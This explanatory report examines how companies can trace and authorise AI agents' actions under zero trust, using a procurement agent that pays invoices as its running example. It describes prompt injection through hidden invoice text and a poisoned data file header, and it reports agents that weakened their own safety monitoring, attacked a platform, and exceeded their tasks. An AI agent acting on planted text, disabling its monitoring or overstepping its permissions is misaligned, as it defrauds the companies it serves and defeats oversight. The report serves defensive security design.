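| Time | 12 November 2026, 02:14:07 | 12 November 2026, 02:14:07 |
| Action | Approve payment | Approve payment |
| Object | Invoice 1047, €4,180 | Invoice 1047, €4,180 |
| User | anna.weber | anna.weber |
| Actor is an agent | (no such field) | Yes |
| Agent | (no such field) | procurement-agent-01 |
| Agent session | (no such field) | 7f3c-20e1 |
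| Network address | A cloud provider's server | A cloud provider's server |
| Result | Succeeded | Succeeded |

An investigator who reads the entry under the borrowed identity learns that someone or something with Weber's access approved the payment. The hour and the network address suggest automation, but Weber could have been working late through a remote desktop. The investigator would have to question her and search other systems. If the payment looked fraudulent, the obvious response would be to lock her account, which would also stop her own work.

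*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that such an action is indistinguishable from the person's own in every downstream log. That is slightly too strong, since times and addresses can offer clues, but they would rarely settle a dispute over who approved a payment.

The entry that names the agent is much more useful. The investigator can find the agent's other payments, suspend the agent without touching Weber's account, and use the session number to look up which invoice it had just read. But the entry still doesn't show that Weber asked for this payment. Her name may be there only because she set up the connection months ago.

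### What platforms record today

GitHub's logs can help tell an agent's actions from a person's. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events* lists fields that mark the actor as an agent, identify the person who started the event, and give the session number where there is one. When Copilot's cloud-based coding agent changes source code, the commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and it links to the full session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

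The MCP servers that AWS runs for its customers label every call they make to another AWS service, and customers can use the label to separate AI-driven actions from human ones. The label only records that a request came through one of these servers, so requests from an agent that calls AWS directly with an engineer's key wouldn't carry it.

Identifying agents takes more work in Microsoft's audit logs, which don't distinguish agent identities by default, according to Microsoft's FAQ on those identities. An agent's actions appear as those of a service principal (Entra's term for an application's account) or, if the agent has a user account, as those of a user. Microsoft's logging documentation describes a newer field, "agentType", in which any value other than "notAgentic" means that Microsoft has registered an agent's involvement. These events are still mixed in with ordinary application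 and user events, so an analyst has to know to check the field. The field also depends on the company having given the agent an agent identity. If the procurement agent used Weber's login, Entra would presumably record only Weber.

Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a test in which tracing an agent's email took three logs, even though the agent had its own identity. The agent sent an outside executive an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" on Graeber's behalf. The mail log identified both the agent and the user, but it listed the agent only as a long code and gave a network address belonging to Microsoft. Graeber used a token number and a request number to find the matching entry in Microsoft's API log, which showed the true address. He then found the agent's name and permissions in the sign-in log.

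The evidence was spread across three logs, and no field explicitly recorded that the agent was acting for a user. Graeber inferred that from a combination of two values. A company that collects only the mail log, or deletes the sign-in log after a month, may not be able to assemble the same evidence.

### When an action passes through several agents

Attribution gets harder with every handover. An employee may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second agent, which then calls a tool that writes to a database. Each step can use a valid identity and still lose the link to the employee's original request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "attribution gap". To close it, each step has to carry a record of the task and its approved limits, for example in a token that identifies both the person and the agent, and the company has to keep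 the logs from every step long enough for someone to search them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that tools may operate outside the part of the system that a company monitors.

In the Strata survey, 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments, 46% could in some, 9% couldn't at all and 16% weren't sure. This suggests that complete tracing is rare, and the 45% who reported end-to-end session tracing may not all have it everywhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. The survey doesn't support that claim, because the three-quarters include the 46% who can trace actions in some environments.

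When the agent belongs to another company, the evidence is also split between organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that the affected service has records of the harmful actions, while the model's vendor has the logs that link a session to an account. Neither has an efficient way to match the two. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reconstructing an agent's autonomous attack on it while OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Human attackers cause the same difficulty. SaaS customers face a milder version of it, since the platform's vendor may hold the prompts while the customer sees only the resulting changes.

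### Whether anybody wanted the action

A log can accurately show that the procurement agent approved invoice 1047 without showing whether it should have. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) explains part of the reason, using posts by agents on a social network called Moltbook. For any post that an agent writes on its own initiative, a person could have given private instructions that would produce exactly the same post, so an observer who sees only the post can't tell which happened. Exceptions, such as a reply that comes too quickly for a person to have written and sent instructions, don't cover most activity.

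Likewise, an approved payment looks the same whether the agent followed its normal task, a clerk's request or a line of text planted in an invoice. Investigators can tell these cases apart if the instructions are recorded as well as the action. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes an option that sends prompts, responses and tool calls to the customer's own security system. A similar record for the procurement agent could show that it read an invoice containing new bank details and changed the supplier register directly afterwards.

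Such records can contain confidential messages and contracts, which makes the log a target for attackers. They are also long and repetitive, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this makes it hard to extract anything meaningful from them. The manufacturer handles 400 invoices a month, so nobody there is going to read every session.

Software can do some of the reading. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's current goals with an approved baseline and raising an alert when its stated intentions don't match its actions. They also warn that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. For example, such a model might not flag a €4,180 payment to an existing supplier, because payments like that are normal for the procurement agent.

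A narrow rule would probably do better for the case that matters most. The manufacturer could raise an alert whenever a supplier's bank details change in the week before a payment to that supplier. This rule requires no assumptions about how agents behave, and it would also catch a dishonest employee. The manufacturer would need records from both the supplier register and the payment system, and someone to phone the supplier. Some alerts would be false because suppliers change banks, but with 1,200 suppliers the number should be manageable.

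All of this relies on logs that the agent can't change. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. The agencies advise companies to deny agents write access to logs, use several independent monitoring systems and hold any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it. The manufacturer can do this for an agent on its own cloud account. When a SaaS vendor runs the agent, the vendor usually also writes and stores the log, and the customer can do little more than export a copy promptly.

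Even a good alert may come too late to prevent a loss. The procurement agent can change bank details and approve a payment within seconds, so an alert that a clerk reads the next morning helps only if the bank hasn't yet sent the money. To prevent the loss reliably, the company would have to block the payment automatically.

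## What does zero trust require, and did it ever assume a human user?

To block a fraudulent payment before the money leaves, a company needs a system that judges each request and can refuse it. Zero trust is a plan for building one. Its main standard has covered software as well as people since 2020, and the focus on employees with laptops comes mostly from the guidance and products built on that standard. If zero trust had been designed only for people, its trouble with AI agents would be unsurprising, and companies would probably need a new framework.

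### From the firewall to the individual request

Companies used to put their systems behind a firewall and trust most of what was inside. An attacker who got past the firewall could then move from system to system with little resistance. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised "de-perimeterisation", the idea that companies should stop treating a request's network location as a reason to trust it. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

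Google put similar ideas into practice with BeyondCorp, which it described publicly in 2014. Its employees could reach internal applications from any network, and access depended on who they were and which device they were using. So the best-known early implementation was designed for employees with company laptops.

NIST published its standard account in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, tell companies to assume that an attacker is already inside and that their own network is no safer than anyone else's. They set out seven tenets, which they call an ideal that a company may not fully reach. The right-hand column applies each one to the procurement agent:

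| Tenet | What it means for the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect | The contract store and payment system each need protection, not just the network |
| 2. Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | A request from the company's own cloud account earns no trust for that reason |
| 3. Grant access to each resource per session, with the least privilege the task needs | Access to contracts doesn't open the payment system, and reading a contract doesn't justify editing it |
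| 4. Decide by a dynamic policy that considers the requester, its software and its machine, and possibly its behaviour and surroundings | The decision can take in the agent's identity, its software version, the hour and its recent requests |
| 5. Monitor the security of all machines and software | An unpatched server can cost the agent its access |
| 6. Authenticate and authorise before access, and keep re-evaluating | The company can check again partway through the agent's work |
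| 7. Collect as much information as possible and use it to improve security | The agent's past requests help the company to tighten its rules |

The procurement agent's unneeded editing rights already violate the third tenet. If a manufacturer granted them while claiming to follow zero trust, the first problem would be its own failure to comply, rather than a flaw in the standard.

### How one request gets a decision

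Suppose the manufacturer has built the full architecture, and at 02:13 the agent wants to read the contract behind invoice 1047. The request goes through these steps:

1. It arrives at the policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the contract store. The gateway opens, watches and closes connections, but doesn't decide who gets one.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the policy decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine makes the decision and the policy administrator carries it out.
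3. The policy engine runs a "trust algorithm", the procedure that turns everything the company knows about the request into a yes or a no.
4. The engine logs its decision. If the answer is yes, the administrator issues any credential needed for the session and instructs the gateway to open the connection.
5. The agent reads the contract. The administrator can end the session after a time limit, when the work is finished or if a security alert comes in.

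The trust algorithm draws on five kinds of information: the request itself, the records about the requester and its privileges, the state of the machine it is using, the requirements of the resource, and intelligence about current attacks. Rose and colleagues leave companies two design choices. The first is between a checklist, where the request must meet every criterion, and a score. They give no formula for the score, but the simplest would be a weighted sum:

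score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each *v* is the result of one check, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that check. The engine grants access if the score exceeds the threshold for the requested resource. A lower score can still allow partial access, such as reading a file but not changing it.

The other choice is whether to judge each request alone or against the requester's history. Using the history takes more work but can reveal a compromised account. In one of their examples, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and the system sends an alert when the number suddenly passes 100. A company could apply the same rule to the procurement agent.

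The policy engine can only evaluate requesters it has information about, so Rose and colleagues tell companies to survey their accounts, machines and workflows first. They expect unknown Shadow IT to cause problems at this stage, because the engine will deny requests when it has too little information to evaluate them. This would also catch a shadow agent with an unknown identity, but not one that used Anna Weber's login, since the engine has a complete record of her.

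### What the standard says about software

The standard covers the procurement agent as written. Rose and colleagues use "subject" for anything that requests access, including applications and "other non-human entities" as well as people. They use "user" only in passages about a human. They expect a company to identify its subjects, including service accounts, before it starts adopting zero trust.

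They also anticipated much of the present problem. They discuss, in a short passage on threats, AI and other software agents that manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They describe how to authenticate these agents as an open issue. An agent might face weaker login requirements than a person, such as an API key instead of multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone). An attacker who could interact with the agent might then "trick the agent" into granting more access or doing a task on the attacker's behalf.

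This is the confused deputy problem, described more than two years before ChatGPT came out. But the passage covers only agents that help run the zero trust system, not agents that do other work, such as paying invoices. Rose and colleagues suggest regularly retuning an agent that mistakes attacks for normal activity or normal activity for attacks, but the passage gives no remedy for an agent that an attacker has tricked.

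The definition of a subject also doesn't fully fit an agent. In one place, Rose and colleagues describe an approved subject as a combination of user, application and device. For a clerk at her desk, that is Weber, her browser and her laptop. The procurement agent has an application and a server, but it is unclear who the user is at 02:13. The company could leave the user blank or enter Weber's name, but entering her name produces the misleading log entries that investigators then have to untangle.

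### What NIST's cloud guidance assumes about software

NIST went much further on software in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023). It covers applications made up of many small programs, or services, that call one another over a network. One click by a customer can set off a chain of these calls.

In their design, each service has its own short-lived identity, which other services can verify cryptographically. SPIFFE, a standard for naming and certifying programs, is one way to provide it. A small proxy beside each service intercepts all its traffic and enforces access rules, and the service can't bypass it. The rules can be narrow. In one example, Service 1 may call Service 2 only to read from one public path.

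A rule like that would suit the procurement agent well. The engineers could put a proxy on its outgoing traffic and let it read contracts but not edit them, provided the contract store's interface distinguishes reading from editing. They wouldn't need to know anything about language models to do this.

NIST's guidance already offers a good deal for non-human identities, but it puts a human at the start of the chain of requests. Chandramouli and Butcher justify their user login requirements by saying that "all application requests are triggered by user actions". They want each request to carry a token that represents the user, and each service along the way to check it. This helps when Weber asks an agent for something, because every later step stays linked to her. The procurement agent, however, starts work when an email arrives from a supplier, so the person who triggered the request may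 be someone outside the company, and may be the attacker.

Chandramouli and Butcher's advice on writing rules also assumes that a service's current calls show which calls it will need later, an assumption that has little to do with people. Organisations often don't know which of their services need to call each other, so the advice is to observe current calls and write fine-grained rules to match. This should work for a conventional service, whose calls follow from its code. But a month of observing an agent could miss a call that it will legitimately need in the second month. It could also record unnecessary calls, which the rules would then permit.

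The standards provide for people, who can answer a challenge, and for conventional programs, which behave fairly predictably. An agent often can't answer a challenge and doesn't always behave predictably. This seems a bigger difficulty than the standards' supposed focus on humans.

### Where practice centres on people

Rose and colleagues present zero trust as a response to remote workers, personal devices and cloud services. The first two concern employees, and the advice companies have received about what to build reflects that focus.

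*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 1800-35, June 2025) is NIST's practical guide to zero trust. For it, NIST and 24 technology companies built 19 example systems in a laboratory, using commercial products. The guide's definition of a subject again includes applications, servers and other non-human entities, but its examples of who might request access are employees, partners, contractors and guests.

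The demonstrations also lean toward human users. Only one of the eight groups is devoted to services calling other services. Others cover an employee on a company laptop or a personal device, a partner's employee, a guest, and a thief with a stolen login. The count reflects the demonstrations' focus rather than the products' capabilities, and some of the other demonstrations would also apply to agents. In one, the company grants privileges for a single part of a business process and then revokes them, which would be close to ideal for an agent that needs access to one contract to process one invoice.

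The early builds also checked mainly one side of the connection. Two of the first builds verified the user and the health of the requesting device, and repeated those checks during the session, but neither verified the identity or health of the machine that held the data. NIST says this was largely because products did not work together without custom integration. Even in later builds, separate decision points often didn't share information, so one might have data showing that a laptop was out of date while another had data showing that its user was behaving oddly.

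CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, a roadmap for US government agencies, is similarly mixed on whether users are human. Its five "pillars" are identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. According to Microsoft, CISA's definition of identity includes "nonperson entities". Yet SC Magazine's *CISA updates zero trust maturity guidance* highlights multi-factor authentication and real-time detection of identity risks for the identity pillar, and continuous compliance checks for devices.

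Agencies that work with these pillars also tend to start with human users. The *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, introduces identity in terms of how accounts are created and "how users log into systems", then lists service accounts and APIs as considerations. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the User Pillar* (2023) has "User" in its title. *Use Case 5* from ACT-IAC, which brings together US government and industry technologists, gives machine access its own page, but the aim stated there is still "giving a user the right access under the right conditions".

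The habit matters because common signals behave differently for software. Suppose the manufacturer scores requests to the contract store with four checks and requires more than 0.75. The weights and scores are invented:

| Check | Weight | Weber, 10:00, office laptop | Agent, 02:13, rules written for staff | Agent, 02:13, rules adjusted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of login | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
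| Health of machine | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected location | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected hour | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.50** | **0.80** |

The rules for staff make the system refuse the agent even though nothing is wrong, because the agent has one secret instead of two proofs of identity, calls from a data centre and works at night. Rose and colleagues give an almost identical example of behaviour that should raise an alarm, in which an accountant tries to log in at night from an unrecognised place.

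The engineers would probably adjust the rules so that the agent's server counts as an expected location and every hour counts as normal. The location check then works better than it did for Weber, since people travel and the agent should only call from one place. But the hour check becomes worthless, because it adds 0.15 to every request the agent makes. Without those points, the score would be 0.65 and the system would refuse access. A company could fix this by dropping the hour check for agents and requiring a stronger credential, such as a short-lived certificate, but someone has to notice the problem first. None of the four checks depends on what the agent will use the contract for.

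### How long a decision lasts

The third tenet grants access "on a per-session basis", but Rose and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much one decision covers. Their formal definition of zero trust refers to decisions on each request, and they warn companies not to assume that everything after a successful login is equally valid. Under the third tenet, though, they accept an evaluation made "sometime recently". The sixth tenet allows new checks during a session, for example when the subject requests a new resource or modifies one, but the company's policy determines when these happen.

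A company could therefore cite passages in the standard to justify either a strict policy that checks the agent every time it tries to change a supplier's bank details, or a lax one that checks it only at the start of a session.

The difference is often tolerable for a person, since a clerk might open a dozen contracts in half an hour. An agent that makes one call every two seconds would make 900 calls in the same time.

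Companies are under pressure to make fewer checks to save time and money. Chandramouli and Butcher would ideally authenticate a service on every request, but they think this would slow responses too much. They settle for authenticating it when a connection opens, and suggest keeping connections short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes. Their proxies can still apply authorisation rules to each request within the connection, so the system might confirm the agent's identity only twice an hour and still refuse every attempt to edit a contract.

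### The area behind the checkpoint

A checkpoint controls only what passes through it, however often it makes decisions. Rose and colleagues write that an enforcement point "cannot apply additional policies beyond its location in the flow of traffic". They call the area behind it the "implicit trust zone" and compare it to the area near an airport's gates. Passengers go through security once and then mix with staff and crew, and the airport treats everyone there as trusted. They conclude that companies should make the zone as small as possible by moving enforcement points close to the resources.

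That is feasible when a company runs its own systems. Rose and colleagues noticed that many SaaS products don't let customers install their own zero trust components, and for those products they recommend an approach that relies mainly on the requester's identity. In practice, the customer often controls the login and the vendor controls everything after it. The whole product can then become something close to a trusted plane, where any requester that gets past the login is trusted throughout.

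If the manufacturer's supplier register and payment system are part of the same finance product, and the company's only checkpoint is the login, an agent that has logged in can change the bank details and approve the payment without another check. The standard would call for a second checkpoint directly in front of the payment function, but the manufacturer can't build one there because the function is inside the vendor's software.

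## Where do zero-trust checks fail for an agent that is correctly authenticated?

A checkpoint directly in front of the payment function would stop a wrong payment only if it could recognise one. Suppose a supplier sends the manufacturer an invoice for €9,400 when the contract price is €4,180. The invoice includes a note in small grey type at the bottom, addressed to any software reading it, that the two companies agreed the higher price by phone. The procurement agent accepts the note and asks the payment system to approve €9,400, which is well within its €50,000 limit.

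The request comes from the expected server with a valid credential, and the agent has permission to approve payments. Under the scoring rules that the manufacturer adjusted for the agent, this request would get 0.80, the same as a correct one, and pass. The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. A zero trust check establishes which identity is asking and whether that identity may perform this action on this resource.
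2. Text planted in a document, or a mistake by the model, can change the purpose of the agent's actions. It doesn't change the agent's identity, credential or server.
3. The check therefore receives the same information as it would for a legitimate request.
4. So it approves any action within the agent's permissions, whatever the purpose.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure on supercomputers, where the defender's toolkit "checks identity, but not intent". A research agent reads a data file with instructions hidden in its header, then leaks data under the researcher's login. The agent passes authentication because the login is valid, and authorisation because the researcher is allowed to open the same files.

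Zero-trust checks can also fail without an attacker. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses the term "excess-authority errors" for actions that go beyond what a task reasonably requires. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case in which an assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking a class.

Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because a company can give the check more information. The standard by Rose and colleagues lets policies consider behaviour and surroundings, and it does not prevent a rule that no payment may exceed the contract price. That rule would stop the €9,400 payment without any information about the agent's purpose. Accountants have long compared invoices with purchase orders, but here the comparison has to happen outside the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini,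 Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical finance agent that both validates invoices against purchase orders and triggers payment, so an attacker who controls the agent also controls the comparison.

The standard's third tenet limits access to what the task needs, but none of the five kinds of information that feed its trust algorithm describes the task. A company can add that information, but the standard doesn't explain how. The checks therefore fail partly in principle, because identity and permissions alone can't reveal a purpose. They also fail partly in implementation, because many wrong payments would break an ordinary business rule that nobody has turned into a check.

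### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had given a compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that the compiler could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

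Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare. It needed the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

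Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it and so could not pass one to the compiler.

The procurement agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it works with the manufacturer's authority but reads text from suppliers. The manufacturer could give it capabilities for one contract and one invoice at a time, which would prevent it from accessing the other 5,999 contracts. But the agent would still need authority to approve the supplier's invoice, which is enough for the €9,400 fraud.

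A compiler's programmers can specify in code what each file is for, and the compiler will follow that every time. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". It argues that companies can mitigate a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection.

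A complete defence would have to track where the reason for an action came from. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates these attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence something that should be trustworthy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes recording both who passed authority to whom and where content came from. Zero trust checks mostly use the record of authority, which is in order for the €9,400 request. A record of where content came from would show that the case for paying more came from the supplier's own file.

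Researchers define the confused deputy differently, and the definition affects the remedy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits the term to cases where an agent uses its own access to reach a resource for a user who lacks permission. For example, an employee who can't open the salary database might get data from it through an agent that can. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) includes any case where outside text steers an authorised agent into a use that nobody intended.

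A company can prevent the narrow kind by checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's. This wouldn't help with the invoice. If the agent were working for Anna Weber, and she could approve payments up to €50,000, both checks would pass.

### Are dishonest employees the same problem?

A correctly authenticated agent can misuse its access and still pass every zero trust check, just as a clerk who embezzles money can. This limitation isn't new. In their zero trust standard, Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database. They say zero trust should keep the attacker from reaching anything beyond that account's normal access.

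Companies can also reuse their controls for dishonest employees on agents, such as spending limits, audits and separation of duties, where one person enters bank details and another approves the payment. Separation of duties works because it is hard to corrupt two people at once, but two agents that use the same model and read the same invoice may both follow the instructions in grey type. To add much protection, the second approval should come from a person or from software that never reads the supplier's text.

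An attacker can also reach an agent more easily. Anyone who knows the purchasing mailbox's address can send text to the procurement agent at any hour, as often as they like. Fraudsters can email Weber too, and clerks do pay fake invoices. But Weber might phone the supplier about a price that has more than doubled, which the agent can't do because it has no tool for making calls.

### Permissions held minus permissions needed

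If a check can't recognise a wrong purpose, the agent's permissions set the limit on the damage. The goal of least privilege is to bring this difference to zero:

over-privilege = permissions held − permissions the task needs

Subtracting the list of permissions a task needs from the list the agent holds shows which permissions are unnecessary, as well as how many. The procurement agent holds nine permissions, and an ordinary invoice needs all of them except P4 (edit contracts) and P6 (change supplier records). All figures for the manufacturer are illustrative.

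By that count, 22% of the agent's permissions are unnecessary. Counting each mailbox, contract and supplier record separately raises the share to 99.98%. The agent can read 40 mailboxes, read and edit 6,000 contracts, and read and change 1,200 supplier records, which makes 14,440 permissions. An ordinary invoice needs only three of them, one each for a mailbox, a contract and a supplier record. Both counts are correct, but a manager who sees only the 22% would badly underestimate how much an attacker could reach.

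Over-privilege also depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Suppose the manufacturer gives the agent a second job, which is to update a supplier's bank details after a clerk has confirmed them by phone:

| Task | Permissions needed | Over-privilege if the agent holds all nine | Over-privilege if it holds only the eight that cover both tasks |
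|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an ordinary invoice | P1, P2, P3, P5, P7, P8, P9 | P4, P6 | P6 |
| Update bank details | P1, P2, P5, P6 | P3, P4, P7, P8, P9 | P3, P7, P8, P9 |

The engineers can remove P4 without affecting either job. But any fixed list that covers both jobs has to include P6 and P8, the most dangerous pair. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues more generally that one set of permissions for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any single task requires.

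The obvious solution is to issue permissions for each task. Companies gave people permissions by role because changing a clerk's access before each task was impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents don't need this compromise, because their tasks arrive as text that software can use to work out the permissions when it assigns the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises developers to attach permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity.

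This is a good answer for invoices, where the same few steps recur 400 times a month. If an agent has too much access on such a job, the implementation is at fault. But the software needs a trustworthy source to determine which contract the agent needs. The supplier's name on the invoice identifies the contract, but an attacker may have written the invoice. A purchase order in the company's own records would be safer.

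Permissions are much harder to set for open-ended work. If a manager asks an agent why steel costs rose this quarter, it might start with payments, notice a freight surcharge, look for the clause that allows it and then search for an email about the clause. Nobody could have listed those steps beforehand. The company can grant broad access at the start, which leaves the agent over-privileged, or it can approve each request for more access, which slows the work and may teach managers to click "approve" without reading.

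Asking the agent to list the permissions it needs isn't reliable either. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that coding agents tested on AuthBench often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't.

Zero trust doesn't require a fixed list, because its formal definition calls for least privilege on each request. But it offers no way to decide whether an unexpected request for emails is needed for the steel question. The standard relies on somebody knowing what the task needs, which is a problem in principle for open-ended work.

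### One decision for thousands of actions

The procurement agent makes about seven calls per invoice, or 2,800 a month. If its service account uses a key that never expires, and the manufacturer checked the account's permissions only at launch, that one check covers 33,600 calls a year.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit such a stale "allow" decision. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access when it starts up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent. The agent keeps relying on its stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

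Shorter sessions help with part of this. The table assumes an agent that makes one call every two seconds, and a company that can only wait for the session to expire after it discovers an attack. If discovery comes at a random moment, half the session remains on average:

| Session length | Actions covered by one decision | Average actions left after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 14,400 | 7,200 |
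| 30 minutes | 900 | 450 |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 75 |

A five-minute session makes a stolen token far less useful and lets the company cut off a known attacker quickly. It does little against an injected instruction that nobody has noticed. The agent needs about four seconds to change a supplier's bank details and approve a payment. If the session ended between the two calls, the agent would log in again with its valid credential.

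A separate decision on each call would be more useful, because the system could treat a change of bank details differently from reading a contract. This need not be slow. Dantuluri and Sundi measured 2.6 microseconds per decision with a small program they wrote for the purpose and ran on a laptop, so 14,400 decisions would take 37 milliseconds. A request to a separate policy server would take longer, but a language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to choose each action, so speed is a weak reason to check only once a day.

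This gap arises in implementation, though the standard is partly to blame. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, and they name an attempt to modify a resource as a possible reason to check again. But they also leave room for a company to check only once per session and still claim compliance.

### Calls that no checkpoint of the customer's sees

A system can decide whether to allow each call only if every call passes through a checkpoint. One of Rose and colleagues' requirements is that all of a company's business traffic should pass through at least one enforcement point.

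The manufacturer can meet that requirement for the procurement agent because the agent runs in the manufacturer's own cloud account. Its engineers can put a gateway between the agent and its six tools, so that all seven calls for an invoice pass through it. If the vendor of the finance product offered a built-in agent for the same job, none of the seven calls would pass through the manufacturer's gateway. Looking up the supplier, reading the invoice record and approving the payment would all happen inside the vendor's software. The other four calls, to the email system, the contract store and the scan reader, would go directly from the vendor's servers to other providers.

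Rose and colleagues considered traffic between clouds when they described zero trust. They think an application at one provider that uses data at another should connect to it directly instead of sending everything back through the company's network. To control that access, they propose putting enforcement points at the entrance to each application and data source. This works well when the company rents servers and installs its own software on them, but usually not for a finished SaaS product.

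Other checks still apply when the customer has no checkpoint of its own. The contract store verifies the finance vendor's OAuth token and its scopes, and the finance product has its own rules on who may approve payments. A well-run vendor may enforce those rules better than the manufacturer would. But the manufacturer can choose only from the settings the vendors offer. If the contract store has a single scope for reading all contracts, the manufacturer can't limit access to the contract for this invoice.

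The principle of putting a checkpoint close to each resource is still sound here, and it would solve much of the problem if vendors supported it. The failure is in the implementation, which is largely the vendors' responsibility, so customers can't fix it alone.

### Behaviour baselines and unstable habits

If a company sees the agent's calls, it can compare them with the agent's past behaviour, as Rose and colleagues recommend, but this assumes that the agent behaves consistently.

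Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested this with 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Six models did each task ten times, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models. Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls in each pair of runs:

similarity = 1 − (calls to insert, delete or replace ÷ calls in the longer run)

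The average was 0.87, where 1 means identical. Two runs of eight calls that differ in one call would score 0.875. The inputs to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69. For deliberately vague tasks, the overlap fell to 0.52. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, across 8,000 runs, four models each averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions from identical inputs. Yagubyan's models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

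These results suggest that a baseline of the tools an agent uses could work quite well. If the procurement agent has never changed a supplier record, its first attempt should raise an alarm. A baseline of inputs is less promising, which matters because the €9,400 fraud differs from a correct payment only in its inputs. However, some of the variation in Yagubyan's tests was harmless, such as different spellings of a name, and an invoice leaves less room for variation than a vague request.

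Simple volume limits can raise false alarms and also miss fraud. The procurement agent handles about 20 invoices on a working day. If 120 legitimate invoices arrive on the last day of the quarter, the system raises an alarm, but it raises none when one of the usual 20 is fraudulent.

An agent's normal behavior may still be easier to describe than a person's. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) think so in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, but they also note that legitimate adaptation is hard to distinguish from compromise. An agent's behavior can change overnight if the vendor replaces the model. The company then has to rebuild its baseline, and until it does, it must either tolerate false alarms or loosen the limits.

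A badly chosen baseline is an implementation error, but even a well-chosen one cannot detect an attack that stays within normal behaviour. This limit applies to employees as well as agents.

### When one agent relies on another

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, other agents gradually start to accept whatever the procurement agent produces without checking it. Suppose the manufacturer splits its agent into three. One reads the invoice, the next checks the price and the last pays. If all three use the old service account, each of them holds all nine permissions:

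| Agent | Permissions needed | Held | Over-privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | P1, P9 | 9 | 7 |
| Checking agent | P3, P5 | 9 | 7 |
| Payment agent | P2, P7, P8 | 9 | 6 |
| **All three** | **7** | **27** | **20** |

The work is the same, but over-privilege has risen from 2 permissions to 20, or from 22% of those held to 74%. An attacker who takes over the intake agent through the scan reader can change bank details and approve payments, although that agent's job is only to read. If each agent had its own account with only the permissions in the second column, over-privilege by this count would be zero, and the attacker could only read email and send out attachments.

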